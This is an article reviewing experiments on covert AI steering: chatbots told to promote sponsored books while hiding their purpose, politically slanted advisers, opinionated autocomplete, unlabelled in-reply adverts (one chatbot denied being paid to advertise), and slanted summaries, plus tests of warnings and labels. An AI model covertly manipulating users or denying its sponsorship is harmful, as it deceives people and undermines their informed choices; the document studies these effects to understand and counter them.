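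Readers can notice praise, but they can't tell from a dull description whether the book itself is dull. When chatbots were instructed to hide their purpose, the gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and the extra tailoring halved. The gap in caveats fell less, from 55 points to 38. Amayuelas and colleagues also found lopsided caveats in political writing by models that nobody had told to favour a side.

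The political chatbots also influenced users mainly by selecting what to emphasize, which could change a user's budget even if the user agreed with every sentence. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations and found no significant difference in technique between the slanted and neutral versions. The slanted versions differed in framing, with the conservative one focusing on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices and the liberal one on fairness and help for vulnerable residents.

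### How many people noticed

The score for detecting the persuading chatbot's promoted books was only 17.9% because most people suspected nothing and scored zero. In that group, 22.3% said the system was biased, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives about 17.9%. When the chatbot hid its purpose, only 14.6% reported a bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored.

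At least 39% of the people who used the persuading chatbot took a sponsored book and reported no bias. This minimum assumes that everyone who did report bias also took a sponsored book. Some of the 39% would have picked the same book anyway, since a fifth of the books were sponsored.

It is harder to tell whether the 22.3% were discerning or merely suspicious, because every group in the experiment saw some kind of promotion, so a false alarm rate can't be calculated. The search page offers a rough substitute. Its scores imply that about 12% of its users reported a bias, but only 24% of the books they named were sponsored, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. If 12% of people would report bias whatever they saw, d′ is about 0.4 for the open persuader, which is low, and about 0.1 for the hidden one, which is close to guessing.

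People noticed the steering much more often in an earlier shopping experiment. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people discuss two products with a GPT-4 assistant that secretly favoured one of them, and about 61% detected the attempt. An assistant that keeps returning to one of two products is fairly conspicuous, whereas recommending five novels is normal for a bookseller. Even so, about 36% of people would have made the opposite choice if the assistant had favoured the other product. This experiment had no neutral assistant either, so some of the 61% may have been people who suspect any shop assistant of trying to sell them something.

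Of the people who used Fisher and colleagues' slanted chatbots, 54% said afterwards that the chatbot was probably or definitely biased. The study also had a neutral chatbot, but the researchers were interested only in bias that people missed, so they set aside whether its users had called it biased too. If half of those users had, the 54% would be very little evidence that people detected the slant.

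### Whether noticing helped

Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in either task between people who recognised the bias and people who did not. Werner and colleagues found a weaker but still significant effect among people who had noticed the steering.

Neither comparison shows the effect of noticing the bias, because participants were not assigned to notice it. Fisher and colleagues also warn that their sample may have been too small. Only 101 people recognised the bias, and splitting them by party and by the chatbot's leaning leaves about 25 in each group.

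A more basic difficulty is that a hard push is both easier to notice and more effective, so comparing people who noticed with people who didn't can hide the effect of noticing. Suppose a chatbot pushes 100 people hard and 100 gently, and 80 of the first group and 20 of the second notice. A hard push moves people by 10 points if they miss it and 6 if they notice, and a gentle push moves them by 5 and 3 respectively. Noticing cuts the influence by 40% in every conversation. Yet the people who noticed moved by 5.4 points on average and the others by 6.0, because most of those who noticed had received the hard push. From an experiment with 299 people, researchers would probably conclude that noticing made no difference. The bookshop results suggest this is a real danger, since the open persuader was both more effective and easier to detect than the hidden one.

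Noticing bias can also look more protective than it is, because firm opinions may lead someone both to resist a chatbot and to call it biased. This might explain the weaker effect that Werner and colleagues found.

Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly choosing who learns about the steering. The labels in the bookshop came close to this. They raised the detection score from 17.9% to 35.1% but reduced sponsored choices by less than six points. This suggests that many more people can become aware of steering without becoming much better at resisting it.

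### Suggestions that become the user's own words

The gap between noticing an AI's slant and resisting it may be widest when the AI helps people write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to argue one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

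Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in all. In the first, people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. As some of them typed, an AI assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words, all favouring the tests, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, they ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and the list had less effect than the suggestions.

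About 30% of the writers who received suggestions did not accept a single word, yet their opinions shifted too. This would be surprising if people were simply adopting views they had put their names to. Williams-Ceci mentions that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written or infer their opinions from it, or that the suggestions may make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. The last explanation fits the writers who accepted nothing, since someone who rejects a suggestion about fairness in admissions has still thought about fairness. It also fits *Reactive Writers* (2026), which describes people who write with AI as moving from searching their own memory for ideas to judging and elaborating on the ideas it offers.

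Few of the writers realised any of this. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

The second experiment tested whether telling people about the AI's bias would reduce its effect on their opinions. The researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some read a warning before writing, and others learned about the bias right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work, because similar warnings have protected people from misinformation.

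How much can be concluded from this about warnings depends on their wording, which the reports describe differently. Dolan describes an explicit warning that the tool was biased, while Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A writer can't learn from that kind of notice which side the assistant will take. Mor Naaman, another of the researchers, protects himself by writing down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help.

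### Advertisements inside replies

Advertisers would gain most from steering that looks like ordinary help. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that put product placements in its replies, choosing products to suit the conversation and a profile of the user. In their study, 179 participants used a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, believing the study was about its personality. Some saw no adverts, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw adverts with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

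In the group whose adverts were labelled, 49% of people noticed no adverts, even though the chatbot mentioned products about eight times in an average conversation. Across the groups shown adverts, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One person assumed that the chatbot had recommended Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the sponsored links for references, which made the replies look better sourced. People rated GPT-4o more credible and more helpful with unlabelled adverts than with none. The ratings dropped when the adverts were labelled.

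Only three or four people clicked on the "Sponsored" link. About 18 asked the chatbot about the adverts, which seems natural in a conversation but was not a reliable check. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, conclude that the adverts influenced people's product choices. The evidence is weaker than in the bookshop experiment, because it is largely self-reported and nobody had to buy or choose anything. Tang and Shin suggest treating a little-known brand or a sudden change of tone as a sign of advertising. This advice would not have helped with LinkedIn, and it could make people suspicious of small companies that a chatbot recommends on merit.

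### What people do when they find out

At the end of the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues told everyone which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again. In the three groups with a persuading chatbot, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points from roughly a third, so about one in seven of those who had first kept their book gave it up. The share fell by 3.2 points with the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first, and by 1.2 points on the search page, a change that was not statistically significant.

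Salvi and colleagues think that the trust people build up in a conversation may be unusually fragile once they learn that someone was trying to sell them something. People may also expect shops to sell the top places in search results but not expect the same of a chatbot. But search users had less to regret, since only 22% of them had chosen a sponsored book, compared with 61% of those who talked to the open persuader. Judging by the published significance tests, the difference between the search page and the chatbot that merely placed sponsored books first could easily be due to chance.

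The labelled group's result is the most puzzling, because they had known from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, yet they gave up their books at the same rate as people who had not known. Perhaps they had seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. The researchers also described the experiment at this point as a study of manipulation, a much harsher term than "Sponsored".

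Tang and colleagues saw a similar change. People mostly began to dislike the adverts only after the questionnaire started asking about products and advertising. Many then called the practice manipulative or intrusive.

### OpenAI's promise about advertising

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, at first to American adults on its free and Go plans. By the end of August, the adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026, last updated 11 August), the company promises that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are always labelled and visually separate from the reply.

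Other rules have been less stable. The same page still contains the February statement that adverts may not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. A day after the update, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI was permitting some health and finance adverts and had changed its rules four times since March. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* that the company was also testing display adverts in October.

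Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's promise to keep adverts separate from ChatGPT's answers. Search Engine Land reports that SE Ranking, a marketing software company, entered more than 50,000 shopping-related requests. About 26% of the replies came with adverts, all of which appeared below the reply. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) adds that OpenAI selects adverts separately from the system that writes the replies, using a language model that reads the conversation and suggests which adverts to show.

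None of this shows whether advertisers affect the text above the advert. To find out, researchers would have to ask ChatGPT the same questions with and without an advertiser that has a stake in the answer, and compare the responses. OpenAI reported in March that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is poor evidence that the answers are independent of advertisers, because Tang and colleagues' hidden adverts did not lower trust either.

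If OpenAI keeps its promise, the bookshop results are fairly reassuring about these adverts, because placement without persuasion hardly changed what people chose. The results are less reassuring about Sponsored Agents, which are business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking on an advert. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of them in September. People who click will know that a company is behind the conversation, but the labelled group in the bookshop knew this too, and 55.5% of them took a sponsored book.

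### Why recognition may not stop the steering

To resist a slanted answer, a person needs to know what an unslanted one would have contained. A book buyer who recognises the sales pitch still knows little about the other books, because the chatbot wrote so little about them. Recognising the pitch only helps if it leads the buyer to look elsewhere.

People who correct for a slant without checking other sources have to guess its size. The mayors in Fisher and colleagues' experiment could suspect that their adviser was conservative, but they had no obvious way to calculate how much of the advice to ignore. Some people may also notice bias only when asked about it, and the researchers asked after participants had made their decisions.

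Other users may notice the steering and reasonably not mind. The sponsored books were as good as the rest on average, so a reader who recognised the pitch and liked the sound of the novel lost nothing by choosing it. Similarly, a good argument for spending more on schools is still good when a liberal chatbot makes it. Users who notice the steering and are still influenced are therefore not always making a mistake, and an experiment that counts every change of mind as a failure to resist will exaggerate the harm.

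Knowing specifically how an AI has been set up to steer them can still help users resist its influence. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people a campaign chatbot's instructions halved its influence, but labelling the text as AI-generated had no effect.

### What a short task leaves out

The bookshop's customers had agreed not to look up the books online. The researchers needed this rule to control what people read, but it took away the best defence that ordinary shoppers have. Ordinary shoppers also have more reason to check, because they are spending their own money. The bookshop's customers were choosing a free book, and the purchase in Werner and colleagues' experiment was hypothetical. Fisher and colleagues deliberately picked topics that few people had opinions about, such as covenant marriage. A chatbot would probably have more trouble changing minds about abortion.

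Other simplifications probably make the results too low. The sponsored books were chosen at random, whereas a real advertiser would pay to reach the readers most likely to want its book. Tang and colleagues' chatbot placed an advert in every reply where one was remotely relevant, and a company that placed one only once a week would be much harder to catch.

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and measured opinions or choices immediately afterwards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not test whether the shifts lasted for weeks, and Fisher and colleagues could not say how people would react to a chatbot they had used for months. Regular users might learn its habits or come to trust it more. Longer studies, such as the eight-week field experiment described later, are better suited to finding out which. Participants in a short task also cannot stop using the chatbot, which is the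 most ordinary way to show distrust.

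## Experiments with summaries that look like plain information

Most people who ask an AI a question probably don't encounter covert steering. They ask about a strike a century ago, or whether a camera is any good, and get a paragraph that looks like a neutral summary. Researchers have tested the influence of such summaries in two ways. Some showed people text that a model had written without instructions to take a side, and checked whether their opinions changed. Others deliberately slanted the summaries, which makes an effect easier to detect but can't show how often ordinary summaries are that slanted.

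### A slant nobody asked for

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to write as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries with a liberal or conservative slant. The researchers produced the slant by giving the model political opinions taken from survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

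Afterwards, people answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether a curriculum should promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them.

| Text | Origin of the slant | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | SD effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | (baseline) | 3.47 | | |
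| GPT-4o, default | Arose by itself | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | Written in | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | Written in | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default text moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal text. A shift of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving by a full point and the rest not moving at all. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes the shift as a change from leaning moderate to leaning somewhat liberal. That makes the shift sound larger than it is, because the two averages fall on either side of 3.5, the halfway point between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal".

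The evidence for the default effect is also weaker than for the liberal one. If the four groups were about equal in size, the experiment had a little under a 60% chance of detecting an effect that small, and experiments that only just detect an effect tend to overestimate it. The default text had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each was analysed separately. With perhaps 160 readers of each kind per text, a real effect could easily be missed, but the researchers' further analysis moderately supported there being no effect within these groups. The liberal text had similar effects on all three, while the conservative text significantly affected only conservatives.

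A neutral text could also produce the same gap if Wikipedia's account of the strike, which served as the baseline, leans slightly to the right. Shu and colleagues have some evidence against this, since GPT-4o tended to frame many similar events in a liberal way even when it was not told to be a historian.

Summaries can also change the tone of less political material, such as product reviews. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on summarising Amazon reviews and news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that the models changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases, but this figure is an average over reviews and interviews. The individual models' results average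 about 22% for reviews and 30% for interviews.

Some of these changes may be labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of the originals and, independently, 8% of the summaries, about 15% of pairs would differ even if no summary had changed the tone. The errors probably aren't independent, since a mixed review tends to produce a mixed summary. Still, three of the six models changed the tone of only 14.5% to 16% of reviews, and rates that low are hard to distinguish from labelling error.

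The researchers then recruited 70 people to read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals, and they were willing to pay 4.5% more. (The university's "32% more likely" is a difference of 32 percentage points. In relative terms, stated purchases rose by about 62%.)

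The models produced the slant in these summaries without being asked to, but the researchers picked extreme examples of it. Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that they used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, which covered four of the models, about 4% of review summaries made such a change. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably have put buyers off. The experiment therefore shows that a badly distorted summary can persuade shoppers to buy a headlamp, but not that AI summaries make them buy more overall.

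One reviewer objected that the study did not compare the models with human summarisers, and that a change of tone is sometimes reasonable editorial judgement. Alessa and colleagues replied that nobody could employ people to summarise reviews on this scale, so the useful question is whether the models' changes are acceptable. That is a fair answer for a company deciding whether to use the models, but it does not show whether the models distort reviews more than a person would.

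### Two summaries of the same search results

Ordinary summaries differ from their sources in several ways, so it is hard to tell which one influenced the reader. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) removed most of this uncertainty in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* by deliberately slanting the summaries. They made mock search pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. GPT-4o wrote 100-word summaries of these results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. In April 2025, each of 2,004 Americans saw either a page with one of these summaries at the top or in the middle, or a page with no summary.

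On a six-point scale, the benefit summaries made people's attitudes 0.38 points more favourable and the harm summaries made them 0.40 points less favourable, about a quarter of a standard deviation each. Two groups who saw identical search results ended up almost 0.8 points apart because of a paragraph that added no information. The harm summaries also lowered people's intention to consume the product by 0.35 points and moved their views on regulation by 0.34 points. The benefit summaries had no significant effect on either.

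The summaries changed people's views even though the evidence each one left out was a few lines away on the same page. Participants may not have read that far. The results weren't clickable, and the median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes. But many people also skim a page and move on when they search.

Putting the summary at the top moved attitudes further than putting it in the middle, by 0.26 points for harm summaries and by a smaller, non-significant amount for benefit summaries. Position had no significant effect on intentions or on views about regulation. Moving AI summaries further down a search results page might therefore reduce their influence a little, but would be unlikely to remove it.

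### What people read first

Position matters more when people read one text and form an opinion before they see the next. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this with the AI summaries of customer reviews that Amazon shows on its product pages. They took the real summaries for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and bin bags, and slanted them by reversing the judgements by hand, so that "fast" autofocus became "slow". Each of 278 Americans rated all four products as possible purchases for a friend. They rated each product three times: after the seller's description, after the AI summary and after four real customer reviews. Some people read the summary before the reviews, and others read it after them.

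The researchers' statistical model gives these average shifts in attitude towards the summary's side, on a five-point scale:

| | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

A negative summary had a large effect when it came first. The rating scale may explain part of the difference between the effects of negative and positive summaries, because people who have just read a seller's description may already like the product and have little room to rate it higher. The reversed summaries were also more extreme than the ones Amazon usually shows, so real ones would probably affect people less.

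Customer reviews influenced people about equally whether they came before or after the AI summary, and when the two disagreed, people sided with the reviews. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source people read anchors their judgement, but in that case reviews should also have lost influence when they came second, as the AI summaries did. It looks more as if people rely on an AI summary until they find a source they prefer.

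Reviews can correct a summary only if people read them. Amazon and Google put the AI summary first, and some users stop there. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which AI summaries raised purchase rates and shifted users from reading detailed reviews to looking at more hotels. The summaries may have increased bookings by saving people time rather than by flattering the hotels. Either way, users put less effort into reading the kind of text that corrected the summaries in the Amazon experiment.

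### Summaries of other people's opinions

AI summaries also tell people what others think, for example in a long social media discussion. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 people simulated political discussions, some with a written summary of the arguments and some with the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The percentages moved people towards the majority view more than the comments alone did. The written summaries made polarised discussions seem balanced, and people who read them changed their opinions less.

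The false balance seems to have come from the format rather than from an instruction to mislead. A paragraph explaining each side's arguments gives little idea of how many people are on each side. The balanced answers that both liberals and conservatives liked in Stray and colleagues' rating study could have the same fault if readers took two equally long paragraphs to mean that opinion was evenly split.

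It isn't obvious which kind of summary does more harm. People who read the written summaries had a less accurate picture of the discussion, but they were also less inclined to follow the crowd, which many would call an improvement. The percentages could be accurate and still add to the pressure to conform. The experiment had only 144 participants and used invented discussions, so it is better evidence that the format matters than of how much it matters.

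A summary can also influence what people say without changing which side they take. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media. With AI summaries, people wrote better comments but participated less, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary. If the summary leaves out an argument, fewer people may think to raise it.

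### Why doubting the AI is not enough

Participants in the Amazon experiment did not especially trust AI. When they ranked the three texts by helpfulness, the customer reviews came well ahead of the AI summary and the seller's description, which were about level. "I listen to people over AI," one wrote. Yet the AI summary moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases, while they ranked it above the reviews in only 15.6%. When the ranking and the measured influence disagreed, participants credited the reviews with the summary's influence about 85% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance.

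Some of the gap may come from the question, because a text can be influential without being helpful. Someone who knows nothing about a camera may change their rating a great deal after reading a vague summary, then learn much more from four detailed reviews. That person could correctly rank the reviews first. The analysis was also exploratory, so it needs repeating with a question about influence. People did have some awareness of what had influenced them, since they tended to rank a text higher when it had changed their rating more, although the relationship was weak.

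In the search experiment, distrust of AI partly protected people from the summaries' influence. The benefit summaries significantly improved attitudes only among people who scored above about 3.4 out of 6 on general trust in AI. The harm summaries affected intentions and policy views only among people with similarly high trust. But their effect on attitudes did not depend significantly on trust, so people who doubted AI still tended to think worse of raw milk after reading one, even if they didn't plan to act differently. Xu and colleagues measured trust after people had seen the page, so the summaries may have influenced the trust scores. They also had no balanced summary for comparison, so people's ratings can't show whether anyone noticed that half the evidence was missing.

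Doubt might fail for several reasons. Sceptics of AI often worry about invented facts, but one who checked GPT-4o's account of the Seattle strike would find the facts correct. The slant was in the emphasis, which is harder to look up. Nobody was using the default text to persuade readers, so persuasion knowledge would not have helped either.

Doubt alone also doesn't push a reader's opinion in either direction. If a summary of harms would lower a trusting reader's opinion of fluoridation by one point, a reader who believes only half of what AI says may still lower theirs by half a point.

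Readers may also be influenced by a claim they reject, as were the writers in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study who accepted none of the AI's suggestions. Someone who dismisses a summary's claim about slow autofocus may still look for the problem in the reviews, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

Wang and colleagues argue that making people more sceptical may therefore achieve little, and suggest showing them afterwards which source had influenced them. Their experiment did not test this suggestion, but it did find that other evidence, four customer reviews, weakened the AI summary's influence.

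### What a single reading can show

Some of these experiments provide much stronger evidence than others. The Yale and search studies each had around 2,000 participants and found effects of about an eighth to a quarter of a standard deviation. The most dramatic figure, the rise from 52% to 84% in willingness to buy, comes from a study of only 70 people that used hand-picked summaries. Each person made several choices, and the published significance test appears to treat every choice as coming from a different person, which overstates the certainty. A 32-point difference is unlikely to be pure chance, but a larger study could find a considerably different effect size.

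Karell, the senior researcher on the Yale study, explains in Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the team deliberately chose little-known events. Karell would have expected no effect for the attacks of September 11, 2001, because most people already have firm views about them. Similarly, in the search experiment, benefit summaries worked better on people who knew less about the topic. This limits how far the results apply to well-known controversies. But people often consult an AI because they don't know much about a subject, so the unfamiliar topics may be closer to ordinary use.

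All of these studies measured opinions or choices soon after people read the text, and none followed the readers for weeks. Karell calls the effects modest but thinks they could build up over many uses, which no one has yet shown. Ten summaries about strikes might each add a little to a reader's support for strikes, or the first might have most of the effect. Ten summaries about different subjects could leave someone leaning only slightly to the left on each. The effects might also fade within days, or other reading might cancel them.

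Small effects could still matter for a public that gets its summaries from a few models. When people learn history from many different books, the authors' slants partly offset each other. If millions of people ask the same model about the strike and it frames the event similarly each time, it pushes them all in the same direction. The size and direction of that push depend on the model. The default text in the Yale study came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and newer models may slant their summaries less or in a different direction.

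## Experiments on warnings, labels and discovered errors

People seldom find out that a summary they read was slanted, so experiments with slanted summaries show little about how that discovery affects their confidence. To study this, some researchers warn people before a conversation that the chatbot may be biased, and others let a chatbot make mistakes and then reveal the right answers.

### A chatbot on the other party's side

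In an experiment DiGiuseppe and Robison ran in December 2025 and January 2026, ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions. Participants first chose between two statements on each of six topics, one a common misconception and the other the view of most academic economists. The misconceptions included the claims that tax cuts pay for themselves and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1 about a misconception they held. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed the model to persuade participants of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

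Before the conversation, one group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read a general notice that AI companies try to reduce bias but that no system is perfectly neutral. A third read that ChatGPT's training text leaned towards the party they opposed, so its answers might too. The fourth read a stronger version with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given money to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A photograph showed Altman with a leading politician from the party they opposed.

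Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% (margin of error 9–35%) and 28% (16–40%). These ranges overlap widely, so the material about Altman in the stronger warning may have added nothing. The general notice changed the result by only 0.03 points, well within chance. Among people who saw no message, 34% abandoned their misconception altogether, compared with 22% of those who read the stronger warning.

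The partisan warnings did not need to be accurate to work. Republicans read that the chatbot leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right, but both groups used the same chatbot with the same instructions. The warnings' effects on the two parties did not differ significantly. The individual facts in the messages were true, but DiGiuseppe and Robison told all participants afterwards that research on the direction of any bias was inconclusive.

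The chatbot argued for the economists' consensus, so the warnings also protected misconceptions. Some readers may dispute the consensus on one or two of the six topics, since whether a government should cut spending in hard times depends partly on political values. A politician who wanted people to keep a false belief could use the same warning against an accurate chatbot. No participant talked with a chatbot that argued for a falsehood, so the results can't show whether the warnings made people better judges or only more suspicious.

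Suspicious people stayed engaged in the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the more argumentative person and, separately, the more dismissive one. After the stronger warning, people wrote more and argued more, but they were not clearly more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think that partisans were defending their side. If so, the effect should be larger among strong partisans and people who dislike the other party, but it did not differ significantly for either group.

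After the stronger warning, people's ratings of the chatbot's arguments fell more than their trust in AI chatbots in general. They rated the arguments 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI to challenge their views again, while their general trust fell by 0.10 standard deviations.

### A chatbot with a motive

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that named no party. Its text said that chatbots make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can prompt them to manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In two studies with 3,208 Americans, some participants read the warning before a chatbot tried to change their political views. The first study used GPT-4.1 to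 argue about housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 to argue about one of 15 topics, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage.

Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin from 37% to 59%. In points the effect was small, about 2.1 on a scale of 100, which is a quarter of the 8.4 points that unwarned people moved on average. The two percentages differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and then averaged them, which weights the studies differently. The size of the reduction is therefore less certain than the margin implies.

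The warning may also have been more effective than it appears. The chatbots nearly always argued against what people had first said, and people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one next time, even without a conversation. If that drift, which a warning can't prevent, accounts for some of the 8.4 points, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

In the second study, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take. This added almost nothing to the warning's effect (a reduction of 3.5 points, against 3.2 for the general warning alone), though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. Orchinik and Rand conclude that the warning protected people from political persuasion in particular. They leave open whether it would also make people resist a chatbot that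 was right, as the partisan warnings did.

### Warnings and labels compared

In other settings, warnings have often had less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot had been instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. Some people saw a banner saying the chatbot was AI. Others saw a banner saying it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these banners added a sentence about the harm this can do. The warnings about agreement lowered trust, but people remained about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends.

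In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial instead. Participants acted as a language model being trained, while a comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Both groups then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to extract money for no stated cause or promoted certain hotels. The odds of giving in were 42% lower in the tutorial group than in the comparison group. The evidence is fairly weak, since the study had 274 participants and the result only just reached statistical significance. The tutorial group also gave in less often to both the charity request and the request for money with no stated cause.

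Two other studies used written text rather than conversation. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) varied whether people thought an AI or a human expert had written a policy message. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tried to lower people's trust in AI before they read a misleading AI-written article. According to the review by Blanchard and colleagues, this lowered trust but did not reduce the article's influence.

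The table includes these studies and the experiments with a bookshop and a writing assistant described earlier. A dash means there is no trust figure to compare.

| Study | What people learned | When | Task | Effect on influence | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is AI | Before and during chat | British policies | None | Rated no colder |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | It is AI and has instructions to persuade | Before and during chat | British policies | Cut by half | Rated 5 points colder out of 100 |
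| *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated* | AI wrote the message | With the text | Policy messages | None | – |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot is AI | During chat | Personal conflict | None | None |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | It may agree when you are wrong | During chat | Personal conflict | None significant | Down 0.11 to 0.18 SD |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | No chatbot is perfectly neutral | Before chat | Economic misconceptions | None | – |
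| DiGiuseppe and Robison | It leans towards the other party | Before chat | Economic misconceptions | Cut by 23% or 28% | Down 0.10 SD (stronger warning) |
| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbots may have motives | Before chat | Political topics | Cut by 48% | None significant |
| Fan and colleagues | How companies train chatbots | Before chat | Donation, scam, hotel | Odds 42% lower | Fell about equally in both groups |
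| Spearing and colleagues | AI information is unreliable | Before reading | Misleading article | None | Fell |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes some books | Before and during chat | Choosing a book | 61% to 56%, not significant | – |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The assistant is biased | Before or after writing | Short essay | None | – |

### Why the results disagree

Labels that only read "this is AI" had no measurable effect in any of the three studies that tested them, probably because people already know they are dealing with AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. These results suggest the rule will do little to reduce persuasion by chatbots that people already recognise as AI.

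Warnings seem to work better when they suggest a motive than when they mention only possible error. The general notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment and the warning in Orchinik and Rand's both left out which side the chatbot would take, but only Orchinik and Rand's worked. Their warning mentioned manipulation, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice was partly reassuring, with statements that chatbots aim for balance and that companies work to reduce bias. The same pattern appears in a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues summarise, where the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. But these experiments differed in many ways besides wording, and nobody has yet tested the two general warnings against each other.

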